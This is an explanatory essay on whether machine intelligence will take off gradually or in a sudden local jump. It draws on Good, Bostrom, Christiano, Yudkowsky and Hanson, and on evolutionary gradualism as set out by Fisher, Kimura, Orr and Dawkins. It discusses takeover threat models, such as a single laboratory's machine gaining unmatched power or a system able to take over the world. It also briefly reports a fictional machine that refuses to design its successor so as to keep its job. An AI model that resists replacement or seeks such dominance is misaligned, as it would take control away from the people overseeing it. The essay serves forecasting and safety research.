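# Will machine intelligence improve gradually or in a sudden local jump? Evolutionary gradualism and the case for fast takeoff

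## How fast, how smooth and how concentrated: three separate questions

Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence use the word *takeoff* for the period in which machine ability goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Some expect ability to rise by small steps in many places at once, while others expect one system, or the project that runs it, to leap ahead of everybody else. Which of these happens would affect how much warning governments, companies and the public get before machines surpass them. It would also affect who holds power afterwards, since a sudden leap could give a single laboratory, or its machine, abilities that nobody else could match.

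Part of the argument comes from evolutionary biology. *Gradualism* is the view that complex adaptations, such as eyes, come from many small changes, each useful or at least harmless. A *saltation* is a large evolutionary change in a single step. The *saltation objection* is that a sudden leap in machine intelligence is as improbable as a complex organ arising from one mutation.

### Good's argument

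The idea behind the whole dispute is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help design better AI systems, and those contribute more in turn. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic account in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

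Good also dealt with two doubts. In one science fiction story, a machine refuses to design a better machine because it does not want to lose its job. Good thought this would not stop the process, since the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. The other doubt came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that nobody need bother to build a machine as clever as a person, since people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that having children was easier, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. Good was guessing how much more it would take to get from human level to well beyond it, and much of the later debate is about the same question.

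The argument implies that machines will become more capable, but it doesn't establish how quickly. Suppose each machine designs a successor twice as capable as itself, so that ten generations multiply ability by 1,024. This takes ten weeks if each generation takes a week, but half a century if each takes five years. The argument also leaves open whether the successors appear in one building or all over the world.

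Good's machine also starts out better than every human designer, whereas real systems can help with design work long before they reach that level. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore defined the *crossover* as the point after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from the work of outsiders. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, illustrates the idea with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its employees spend about 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next round of improvements goes about 1.0005 times as fast. This is self-improvement, but the gain is too small to count as an explosion. If Google's products did nearly everything its employees needed, and all of them got 10 per cent better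 at once, the next round might go close to 10 per cent faster, and the company would have reached something like crossover.

### Speed

Takeoff speed is measured in calendar time. Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long machines would need to get from roughly human level to far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for clues about AI, lists the classes as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). If a takeoff lasts decades, institutions can notice what is happening, argue about it, and test weaker systems before anyone builds stronger ones, but if it lasts an afternoon, they can do almost nothing that they have not prepared in advance. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of the debate, argues that the slower the takeoff people expect,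 the less they should concentrate on getting every technical detail right beforehand, and the more on building the capacity to steer government and corporate policy.

Machines pass people at different tasks in different years, though, so "roughly human level" may not correspond to any particular date from which to measure a takeoff. AI Impacts also notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on economic growth instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the current rate. AI Impacts looked for past doublings that were not preceded by a slower doubling over four times as long. It found them only in prehistory and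 early antiquity, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

Christiano and Bostrom mean different things by "slow". A takeoff could count as slow by Christiano's test and still finish within a decade, which is moderate in Bostrom's scheme. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people had started to say "slow" when they meant "smooth". A smooth takeoff might well take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI would contribute to AI development throughout. In a sharp takeoff, developers would not make serious use of AI in AI development until near the end. So it is better to use "fast" and "slow" only for calendar time and to find another word for smoothness.

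### Continuity

Progress is *continuous* when it passes through visible intermediate steps, and *discontinuous* when one step equals many years of earlier progress. The size of a jump is therefore naturally measured in years. In an example from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, so extrapolating the trend gives 610 today. If a new machine reaches 800, the gain is 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything from 100 years up large.

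Whether progress looks like a sudden jump depends on what one measures. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive energy per unit weight equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They did not clearly improve the cost-effectiveness of explosives, though the evidence there is weak. The result also depends on the curve one fits to the earlier data. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of battleship shows eleven moderate discontinuities between 1637 and 1876 if one assumes linear or exponential growth. If one assumes hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, none of the jumps exceeds ten years. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that progress can look gradual in retrospect, once people know which metric to plot, even if it did not look gradual at the time.

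Passing human level does not require a jump. Chess programs overtook the best human players during the 1990s and 2000s, but AI Impacts found that between 1984 and 2018 the best program's rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate.

The speed and continuity of a takeoff can vary independently, as a simple numerical example shows. Suppose a human-level system scores 100 on a test, and the takeoff is over when some system scores 400.

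| Path from 100 to 400 | Time taken | Largest single step | Kind of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score doubles every month, after doublings that took six weeks and then five | 2 months | Nothing far off the trend | Fast, continuous |
| The score rises by 2 points a year, as before | 150 years | Nothing off the trend | Slow, continuous |
| The score jumps by 100 points overnight, then rises by 2 points a year, as before | 100 years | 50 years of earlier progress | Slow, discontinuous |
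| The score jumps by 300 points overnight, after rising by 2 points a year | One night | 150 years of earlier progress | Fast, discontinuous |

The monthly doubling counts as continuous only because growth had been speeding up beforehand. An observer who tested the best system every two weeks would see it score about 141, then 200, then 283, then 400. Each score would be roughly what the observer could have predicted from the earlier trend, but there would be only two months to respond. On the path with the overnight jump of 100 points, nobody would see the jump coming, but people would have a century to adjust afterwards.

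### Concentration

Either one laboratory or fifty could follow any of these four paths. A takeoff is *local* if one system or project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, and *distributed* if many advance together.

Take fifty laboratories whose systems all score 100, so that each holds 2 per cent of the total. If all fifty double their scores every month, each still holds 2 per cent a year later, although every score has grown 4,096-fold. That is extremely fast and not concentrated at all. If one laboratory doubles every month while the other 49 stand still, it has 6,400 points out of 11,300 after six months, or 57 per cent of the total. (Adding up scores like this is crude. Fifty mediocre chess players do not make a grandmaster, so the real advantage of the leader could be greater than its share suggests.)

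The speed of progress affects how large an advantage a head start gives. If every laboratory's ability doubles each month, a laboratory that is one month ahead has twice the ability of its rivals; if ability grows by 2 per cent a year, the same head start gives an advantage of less than 0.2 per cent. But the speed of progress does not determine whether rivals can copy the leader, or how soon.

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question in 2008, in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson listed conditions that would widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap widens if earlier wins help a competitor win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. It narrows if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they need inputs from one another. Hanson observed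 that the form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, whereas farming and industry left much smaller gaps between winners and losers. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

Yudkowsky suggested that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a better title for the post, and accepted the whole list once Hanson had reworded a sentence. Yudkowsky then added some factors, among them "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. This is Good's loop, used here to explain why one competitor might pull ahead of the others. The two largely agreed on what would make a takeoff local but disagreed about whether AI would meet those conditions. Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months, but has denied that any single project would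 outrun the rest.

### Programs and emulations

"Digital systems" includes *brain emulations* as well as AI programs in the usual sense. A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. It would get its abilities from a scan of a brain that already has them, rather than from design and training as an AI program does. Its makers might therefore need to understand only how to copy the brain's parts accurately enough, not how the brain produces thought. AI programs and emulations are both software, so their owners could duplicate them, run them faster on better hardware and alter them.

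Both routes appear in Good's paper. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn from experience, much like a child. Good also estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. The 2008 debate had separate chapters on emulations, and Hanson and Yudkowsky included guest posts by Carl Shulman on whether emulation could lead to an abrupt takeoff.

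### A short history of the dispute

The modern dispute took shape in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length about whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, a prospect nicknamed "foom". In 2010 a sceptic on the discussion forum LessWrong asked believers in a sudden takeoff for their evidence against gradual development. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011, and in a 2013 technical report Yudkowsky returned to Good's paper and devoted a section to local versus distributed intelligence explosions. Christiano's 2018 essay turned attention to the years before human-level AI, arguing that weaker systems would already have changed the world by then. In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to pin down their differences in online conversations, with Yudkowsky still defending an abrupt takeoff in one place. The question has now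 become more practical, because AI systems do part of the work of AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) identifies the degree to which AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains and possible discontinuities. The report, published by the research organisation RAND and largely drafted by language models under human direction, recommends that the leading laboratories track this internally, since outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signs.

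## The gradualist argument from evolution

The sceptic who asked LessWrong in 2010 for evidence against gradual development drew on biology, where eyes and echolocation seem to have evolved gradually. People who expected a sudden takeoff often pointed to the intelligence gap between chimpanzees and humans, but the sceptic thought this was a single unusual case and a poor basis for a rule.

At its strongest, the saltation objection runs as follows:

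1. General intelligence is a complex adaptation. It depends on many parts that have to work together.
2. Complex adaptations arise by the accumulation of small changes, each useful or at least harmless.
3. A large undirected change to a complex working system almost always does harm.
4. The process by which people improve machines, or machines improve themselves, resembles undirected variation closely enough for the same limits to apply.
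5. So nobody should expect a sudden leap in machine ability without some special reason.

The argument doesn't rule out leaps, but anyone who predicts one has the burden of explaining why machine intelligence would be an exception.

### Darwin's test and Huxley's doubt

Darwin wrote in *Origin of Species* (1859) that natural selection "acts solely by accumulating slight, successive, favourable variations", and concluded that it could produce no great or sudden change. For the eye, his hardest case, he asked readers to imagine a layer of transparent tissue slowly separating into layers of different density and thickness, and the surfaces of those layers slowly changing shape. Any alteration that gives a slightly sharper image survives and multiplies until a better one replaces it. Darwin thought that over millions of years, with millions of individuals varying each year, this could produce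 a better optical instrument than any made of glass.

Darwin also wrote that his theory "would absolutely break down" if anyone could find a complex organ that "could not possibly have been formed by numerous, successive, slight modifications", but he knew of no such organ. Darwin Online's comparison of the book's six editions shows that he left the sentence unchanged from 1859 to 1872.

This test is hard to fail, though. Darwin admitted that nobody knew the intermediate stages of many organs, and he attributed this to extinction. Even an organ that arose in one step would not refute him if small steps *could* have produced it. His argument about the eye is therefore better evidence that gradual change can produce complex organs than that it produced every organ.

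The zoologist T. H. Huxley, who became Darwin's best-known public defender, read *On the Origin of Species* just before it went on sale. He wrote to Darwin on 23 November 1859 that Darwin had found a true cause of new species and had thrown the burden of proof onto his opponents. But he thought Darwin had taken on "an unnecessary difficulty" by accepting so completely the maxim *Natura non facit saltum*, "nature makes no leap". Huxley believed that nature does make small jumps.

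Natural selection requires offspring to vary and to inherit their parents' differences, but neither requirement limits the size of a variation. Darwin could therefore have given up the maxim that nature makes no leaps and kept his theory. Similarly, someone can believe that machines develop complex abilities through long accumulation and still allow that some of the steps are large. Neither Darwin nor Huxley had a way to calculate how large a step could be before it had no realistic chance of succeeding.

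### How often a random change helps

In a 1930 calculation, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher treated an organism as a list of *n* traits, and so as a point in *n*-dimensional space. The organism's fitness depends only on its distance *d* from the optimum, the best combination of traits. A mutation moves the organism a distance *s* in a random direction, usually changing many traits at once. The mutation helps if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

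Suppose a mutation of size s occurs at distance d from the optimum, at an angle θ to the straight line towards it. By the law of cosines, the square of the new distance is d² − 2ds cos θ + s², which is smaller than d² only if cos θ is greater than s/(2d). The cosine is 1 for a move straight towards the optimum and 0 for a move exactly sideways, so a longer step must point more directly at the optimum to end up closer to it.

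Random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly all close to sideways, because there is one line to the optimum and there are n − 1 independent ways to miss it. The cosine of a random direction averages zero and typically strays from zero by about 1/√n. The chance that a mutation helps is therefore about

1 − Φ(s√n / 2d),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve falls below x. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, give an equivalent formula and note that it holds when *n* is large.

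If an organism has 100 traits and is at a distance of 1 from its optimum, the cosine of the angle between a random step and the direction to the optimum typically differs from zero by about 0.1. Extremely small steps help almost half the time. A step of 0.1 helps only if the cosine is above 0.05, which happens about 31 per cent of the time. A step of 0.4 needs a cosine above 0.2, which is two standard deviations from zero and happens only 2.3 per cent of the time. For a step of 0.6, the figure is about 0.1 per cent. A step of 1 could land exactly on the optimum, but its chance of bringing any improvement is below one in a million.

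In Fisher's model, a step of a given size is less likely to help when more traits are involved. With three traits, a step of 0.4 would help 40 per cent of the time. With 100 traits, the same step would help only 2.3 per cent of the time, and with 10,000 traits, a step would have to shrink to 0.04 to have even that chance. Fisher's model is therefore an argument about *complex* adaptations in particular. In a University of Rochester account of his work, the geneticist H. Allen Orr compared Fisher's reasoning to tinkering with the inside of a television, where a few minor adjustments might improve the picture but rewiring everything at random will probably ruin it.

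Whether a step counts as large also depends on how well adapted the organism already is. If it starts at a distance of 4 instead of 1, a step of 0.4 helps 31 per cent of the time, so a badly adapted organism can benefit from large changes that would harm a well-adapted one.

In this model, the size of a mutation is its effect on the organism, summed over all its traits. A mutation that changes one letter of DNA but transforms the whole body is a large step. A one-line correction that transformed a computer program's behaviour would also be large in Fisher's sense.

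### The best steps are not the smallest

Fisher concluded that adaptation must consist of very small changes, but he did not account for the loss of helpful mutations by chance. *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation* (Orr, 1999) credits this correction to the geneticist Motoo Kimura, who published it in 1983. A new mutation begins in one individual, which may die in an accident or leave no offspring. Most mutations that help are lost this way, and the less they help, the more likely they are to be lost. By a standard approximation, a mutation that raises fitness by 1 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through a large population.

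To contribute to adaptation, a mutation must both help and escape this accidental loss. In the simplest version, the chance of escape is proportional to the size of the step, so one can multiply the two. For the organism with 100 traits at a distance of 1, this gives:

| Step size | Chance that the step helps | Chance that it helps and spreads, relative to the best size (100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48% | 14 |
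| 0.05 | 40% | 59 |
| 0.15 | 23% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 93 |
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 27 |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 2 |

Steps of about 0.15 do best, because the smallest steps are the safest but usually disappear, and the largest rarely help.

Kimura's calculation applied to one step at a time. Orr studied the sizes of all the steps a population takes toward an optimum. In one set of simulations with 25 traits, he recorded 50,000 mutations that spread through their populations. Their sizes followed a nearly exponential distribution, with many small steps, fewer medium ones and very few large ones. Populations tended to take larger steps early and smaller ones as they neared the optimum. The largest step a population took toward an optimum was on average far bigger than Fisher's argument implied. If fifty steps follow an exponential distribution exactly, the largest will be about four and a half times the average.

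Orr tried several assumptions about which mutations occur, and the pattern held as long as small mutations were more common than large ones and the average mutation was small compared with the starting distance. He also pointed out that theorists had assumed the extreme gradualist picture, in which a huge number of genes each have a tiny effect, because it made the mathematics easier, and that no argument had ever established it. The picture also fits badly with known cases such as insecticide resistance that depends on a single gene.

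So biology doesn't support the claim that every step is tiny, and Huxley was closer to the truth than Darwin on this point. But even Orr's largest steps covered only part of the distance, and nothing in his results suggests that a population could cover all of it at once. That is enough for the saltation objection, which requires only that adaptation take more than one step.

*Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020) applies this kind of reasoning to a mental ability. The linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky had suggested that one mutation gave humans *Merge*, the operation that combines two elements of language into a larger unit. The paper uses a different result of Orr's, that in organisms already fitter than nearly all their possible variants, the gains from helpful mutations also follow an exponential distribution. Only about one helpful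 mutation in 22,000 then brings at least ten times the average gain. A single mutation that brought a large part of human language would have to be an extreme outlier, though this doesn't prove that none occurred.

Small steps can lead to a dead end. Suppose an organism is 1 unit from its optimum, and two mutations are available that would move it 0.8 and 0.9 units in the right direction. Either is a large improvement by itself, but together they overshoot the optimum by 0.7 units, so once one has spread, the other does harm. Hwang et al. studied populations with a fixed stock of such mutations and found that the number of combinations that no single further change can improve grows exponentially with the size of the stock. A gradual process can get stuck at any of these. Gradualism therefore doesn't guarantee steady progress, though this doesn't make a large random leap any more likely to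 succeed.

### Dawkins on luck

Fisher's model greatly simplifies evolution by representing it as movement towards a known goal. In *Climbing Mount Improbable* (1996), the biologist Richard Dawkins made a more general argument that doesn't rely on the geometry. Living things are improbable arrangements of matter. There are "vastly more ways of being dead than there are of being alive", as the London Review of Books put it in a review of his earlier book *The Blind Watchmaker*, so a random leap to a distant arrangement will almost certainly end at a dead one. A single lucky mutation doesn't explain the eye, because such luck is as hard to believe as the eye itself.

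Dawkins answers by dividing the luck into small portions. Each generation needs only a believable amount, and natural selection preserves what earlier generations gained. A thief trying to open a lock with ten dials of ten digits each faces ten billion combinations if he has to get every dial right at once. If each dial clicks when it reaches the correct digit, a hundred tries are enough. The final combination is equally improbable in both cases, but the clicks let the thief keep partial successes.

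Gradual evolution works only if partial successes are worth keeping. A species can't get worse for a thousand generations in order to become better later, so every intermediate form has to survive on its own merits. Dawkins discusses the elephant's trunk, which must have been useful at every length between a short nose and the present one, though not necessarily for the same purpose. A slightly longer nose might have improved the sense of smell or made calls louder, and perhaps only later versions were any good at picking things up.

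Dawkins accepts that very large mutations happen, and he reproduces a photograph of a toad, reportedly found in a garden in Ontario, with its eyes in the roof of its mouth. But he doubts that natural selection often favours such changes. He distinguishes two kinds of large mutation by comparing them to airliners. A "Boeing 747" mutation would create a complicated structure from nothing, as if a storm in a scrapyard had assembled an aircraft. A "stretched DC-8" mutation extends an existing structure, as the manufacturer did when it lengthened the DC-8's fuselage. The stretched aircraft is much bigger but needed little new design, so Dawkins's argument from improbability has much less force against this kind of mutation.

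That distinction makes Dawkins's argument weaker against some kinds of sudden takeoff than others. If a laboratory runs an existing program on a hundred times as much hardware, the change may be huge, but it resembles the stretched DC-8. The argument is strongest against the scenario in which somebody stumbles on a complete new design for intelligence.

### Carrying the argument over to machines

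The reasoning behind Fisher's model does not require a living organism, so it can also be applied to AI. The organism becomes an AI system, and its traits become everything that affects the system's performance, such as its architecture, training data, learning procedure and hardware. A mutation becomes a change to the design, and fitness becomes how well the system does what its developers want. The more the traits depend on one another, the more likely a drastic change to all of them is to break something.

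Genomes and computer programs are both strings of symbols. *Analysis and Optimization of Probabilities of Beneficial Mutation and Crossover Recombination* (2025) describes how researchers have extended Fisher's approach from smooth spaces to strings. If ten digits are wrong in a string of 1,000 binary digits, flipping one at random has only a 1 per cent chance of improving the string, even though no smaller change is possible. Fisher's figure of one half for tiny changes therefore doesn't apply to strings, and random edits of any size to a nearly perfect string are usually harmful.

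With 500 wrong digits, however, a random flip helps half the time. So it matters very much how far today's AI systems are from the best possible ones. The 2025 paper points out that the distance to an optimum is usually unknown, which has limited the practical use of Fisher's approach. The distance is certainly unknown for AI. If present designs are close to the best possible, a gradualist can argue that large changes will mostly fail. If they are very poor, some large changes may work, and we can't determine which is the case from the calculation alone.

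To rule out sudden jumps in ability, a gradualist must also claim that small improvements in design bring small improvements in ability. Fisher assumed that fitness rises smoothly as an organism approaches its optimum. An AI system might instead improve in small ways for years, with little visible result, until one more small improvement enables it to finish a whole class of tasks. Its measured ability could then jump by many years' worth of earlier progress.

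### Gradual does not mean slow

Even if the saltation objection succeeds, it limits only the size of each step. The total time also depends on how quickly the steps follow one another, as with Good's successive machines. One of the replies to the sceptic in 2010 argued similarly that Darwinian gradualism doesn't forbid rapid evolution. The same reply suggested that progress was already speeding up, since more people working in parallel can do more science and engineering, and machines were beginning to add to their work.

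Biological change can also be quick when the genetic variation for it already exists, because no new mutation is needed. Dawkins gives the example of the peppered moth. Dark moths had long turned up among the pale ones, but birds soon spotted and ate them. When pollution blackened tree trunks in industrial areas of Britain, the dark moths became harder to see than the pale ones and came to outnumber them there.

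A gradualist can therefore accept a takeoff that lasts only months, if it passes through intermediate systems. The objection also does not imply that many projects will advance together, since one laboratory could take every small step itself. Hanson expects rivals to keep up for economic reasons, which need separate support.

### Are the changes undirected?

Fisher's discouraging numbers all depend on the mutation's direction being random. Biologists call mutation "random" in the limited sense that, although it has causes, it isn't biased towards what the organism needs. The saltation objection applies to machines only if their improvement is also random in this sense, and the objection depends on this premise more than on any other.

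Two contributors to the Extropians mailing list debated the argument from evolution in 1998, in a thread titled *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*. One maintained that nature contains no intelligences that enhance themselves. He or she argued that evolution optimises the human brain, which is separate from it, whereas a self-improving AI would optimise itself, and its course would be vastly different. The other answered that AIs would be subject to evolutionary selection just as humans have been, because they would have something like genes, and the structures that reproduced more would become more common.

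The point about "C" optimising "C" shows that self-improvement differs from evolution, but not that the difference affects the size of successful steps. A self-improving machine that altered its code at random would be in the same position as Fisher's organism. To do better, it would have to know something about which changes were likely to work. A gradualist can argue that human developers often know little about this. They try many ideas, discard most and keep the few that raise the score, which is somewhat like mutation and selection.

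But designers don't need to know much. In the earlier example, an organism with 100 traits is one unit from its optimum and takes a step of 0.4. Random steps point on average at right angles to the optimum, and 2.3 per cent of them help. If a designer chose the direction poorly, the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of the optimum might average only 0.2, with the same scatter as before. That corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, so the changes would still go mostly sideways. Half of them would be improvements, roughly twenty times the rate for random steps of the same size.

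## The case for continuous growth spread over many systems

Developers who know even a little about which changes will help can take much larger steps than blind mutation can. Gradualists about AI therefore need arguments that still hold when developers have this knowledge, and the best of these come from economics and engineering.

### A slightly worse machine comes first

Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) rests on two claims. A slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will probably build it first. And this worse version will have almost as large an effect on the world. If both claims hold at every level of ability, people will build a series of gradually stronger systems before any very powerful AI, and those systems will have changed the world a great deal before anyone builds it.

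Competition is supposed to keep progress continuous. Suppose a laboratory could raise a billion dollars today to train a system able to take over the world. Christiano argues that it would almost certainly have been profitable to raise half a billion six months earlier and train one that could merely transform the world, since its owner would have earned enormous sums in the meantime. When many investors are looking for such opportunities, few remain unexploited for long. The argument is much weaker if hardly anyone is looking.

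In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay paragraph by paragraph and then argued with Christiano directly. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that a weaker predecessor nearly always exists but denies that it has nearly the same effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80 per cent slower than the Flyer. A system might contain 19 of the 20 crucial insights and still have nothing like 95 per cent of its successor's ability. Yudkowsky asked where to find the earlier company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 per cent of Amazon's market value. (He also pointed to chimpanzees, which have most of our brain design and almost none of our impact. Christiano's answer is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees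 for usefulness.)

These examples don't all support the same conclusion. No similar company is a tenth of Amazon's size, but Amazon itself once was, and it took years to grow. Amazon is a single winner that grew smoothly, so it is evidence against the idea that rivals keep up, but not against continuity. The reactor supports Yudkowsky's argument better, because a small change to the same pile turned a chain reaction that died out into one that sustained itself. But this abrupt change in behaviour didn't immediately make the reactor much more useful, since the first reactor produced almost no power.

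### What "slow" would look like

Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years (growth of 19 per cent a year) before it first doubles in one year (100 per cent). At 3 per cent a year, roughly the present rate, output takes about 23 years to double. He also expects an eight-year doubling (9 per cent a year) before a two-year one (41 per cent).

In the simplest version of this, output doubles in eight years, then in four, two and one, growing sixteenfold in fifteen years. At 3 per cent a year, it would grow by a little over half in the same period. If a parliament spent four years on an AI law, the economy might double before the law passed. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be far faster than anything in modern economic history, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

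The essay describes the fast alternative as growth that accelerates from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky objected that this was not his view. He expects growth to stay at about 5 per cent until machines kill everybody, so economists would never record a year of 3,000 per cent growth. He was still willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, provided that a machine consuming the solar system in a few days counts as a one-year doubling.

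His main objection to the test is that laws and habits hold output down however good the technology gets. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. Governments could raise output enormously by opening their borders and letting people build houses, but they choose not to, and he saw no reason to expect them to let AIs build the houses. Christiano had already answered this in his essay, arguing that today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be quick, so AI in between will take an intermediate time.

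I would be a mistake to treat this as a refutation of continuity, though.

Machine ability could rise smoothly for years while regulation kept world output on its old path. Christiano's forecast of world output would then be wrong, although his account of how the technology improves could still be right.

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for something closer to the technology itself, but couldn't agree that it was measurable. Christiano proposed tracking how much computing power a fixed task requires as methods improve, or how good the results are on a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought these figures would be nice to know but not obviously relevant to anything important.

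Christiano needs a measure like this because he wants to extrapolate to the point where AI contributes as much as people do. Suppose human researchers produce 100 units of progress every year, while AI produces one unit at first and doubles its contribution annually. AI overtakes the humans in the seventh year. Total annual output grows by 1 per cent in the first year, 14 per cent in the fifth and 56 per cent in the eighth. Growth accelerates sharply, but anyone who had been plotting the AI's share could have predicted it. Christiano expected AI's impact to take about a year to double around the time it matches that of people, and saw no reason why doubling should suddenly take weeks.

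Christiano also made a prediction that people could check sooner. He expected crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy ones, to speed up programming very significantly before anything more drastic happened. Yudkowsky thought that Codex, OpenAI's coding model, had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Coding assistants have since improved through many generations, much as Christiano said they would, but Yudkowsky had not predicted otherwise. He expected further jumps and some imitators, and he denied that a run of useful precursors would rule out a sudden break later.

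### Trend breaks and neglected fields

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a trend break was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. He argued that it departed sharply from earlier progress at Go even though it contained little that was new to AI. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. A few days later, in a conversation with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, Christiano asked what a graph of chess engine quality over time would look like, and whether the arrival of neural networks would even be noticeable on it.

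Christiano attributes the rapid progress in Go to the fact that few people had spent much on it before. Progress sped up when a large, well-funded team took over from lone programmers, and a field that has already received heavy investment offers no such easy gains. In 2021 he estimated spending at around $10 billion a year on AI research and around $100 billion on hardware research. He imagined trillions by the time AI was transforming the world, so a newcomer would be competing with an entire industry.

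The gradualist case is therefore conditional. Christiano said his prediction would have been wrong if AI utterly transformed the world as early as 2025, because the investment he assumed would not have had time to build up. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research and then one day changed their minds.

A good counterexample would have to come from a field where people were already trying hard. When Yudkowsky and Christiano resumed their discussion in November 2021, Yudkowsky offered EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play. He said that if the result was real, it falsified Christiano's view at the frontier of AI, in an area where DeepMind had made a substantial effort. EfficientZero meets the requirement, but learning Atari games quickly isn't very profitable, and Christiano's argument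 is strongest where profits are at stake. Two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had mentioned another result as slight evidence for Christiano's side.

### Thousands of small insights

Christiano's chain of systems could in principle run through a single company. Hanson's arguments are about why it probably won't.

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that repeatedly uses its tools to improve those same tools, keeps the results to itself, and then suddenly emerges able to dominate most industries. The closest real example Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers in this kind of loop. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. By the early 1970s, he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed.

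Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software, because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better tools helped the engineers without improving their brains.

Hanson thinks of intelligence in much the same way, as a large stock of particular knowledge and skills that no single improvement would raise as a whole. He was sympathetic to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that they had extremely different views of how intelligence works. In notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson compares abilities to industries. Google's advances in software gave it a significant advantage in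 its own industry, but a small one relative to the world economy, and no innovation lets a firm outcompete every other firm at everything.

By 2021 Yudkowsky considered this refuted. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, could do many things that nobody had built a separate part for, and Hanson's view had not led people to expect that. I think the objection succeeds against the comparison with industries.

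The point about content holds up better, because language models got their range of abilities from a huge amount of human writing, and several companies were able to collect largely the same writing.

### How lumpy is innovation?

Hanson calls progress *lumpy* if it arrives in a few large packages, and thinks a local takeoff would require AI progress to be unusually lumpy. To see why, suppose each of 1,000 equal discoveries goes to one of twenty teams at random. The average team makes 50 and the luckiest about 63. If the same progress comes in ten large discoveries, at least ten teams make none, and the luckiest typically makes two, four times the average.

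Hanson's *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018) argues that most of the value in past innovation came from many small advances. Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI was different. This successor to AlphaGo discarded human knowledge of Go, taught itself by playing, and became stronger than the versions that had learned from humans. Hanson answered that one large advance, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how the sizes are distributed, though two in a row would impress him more.

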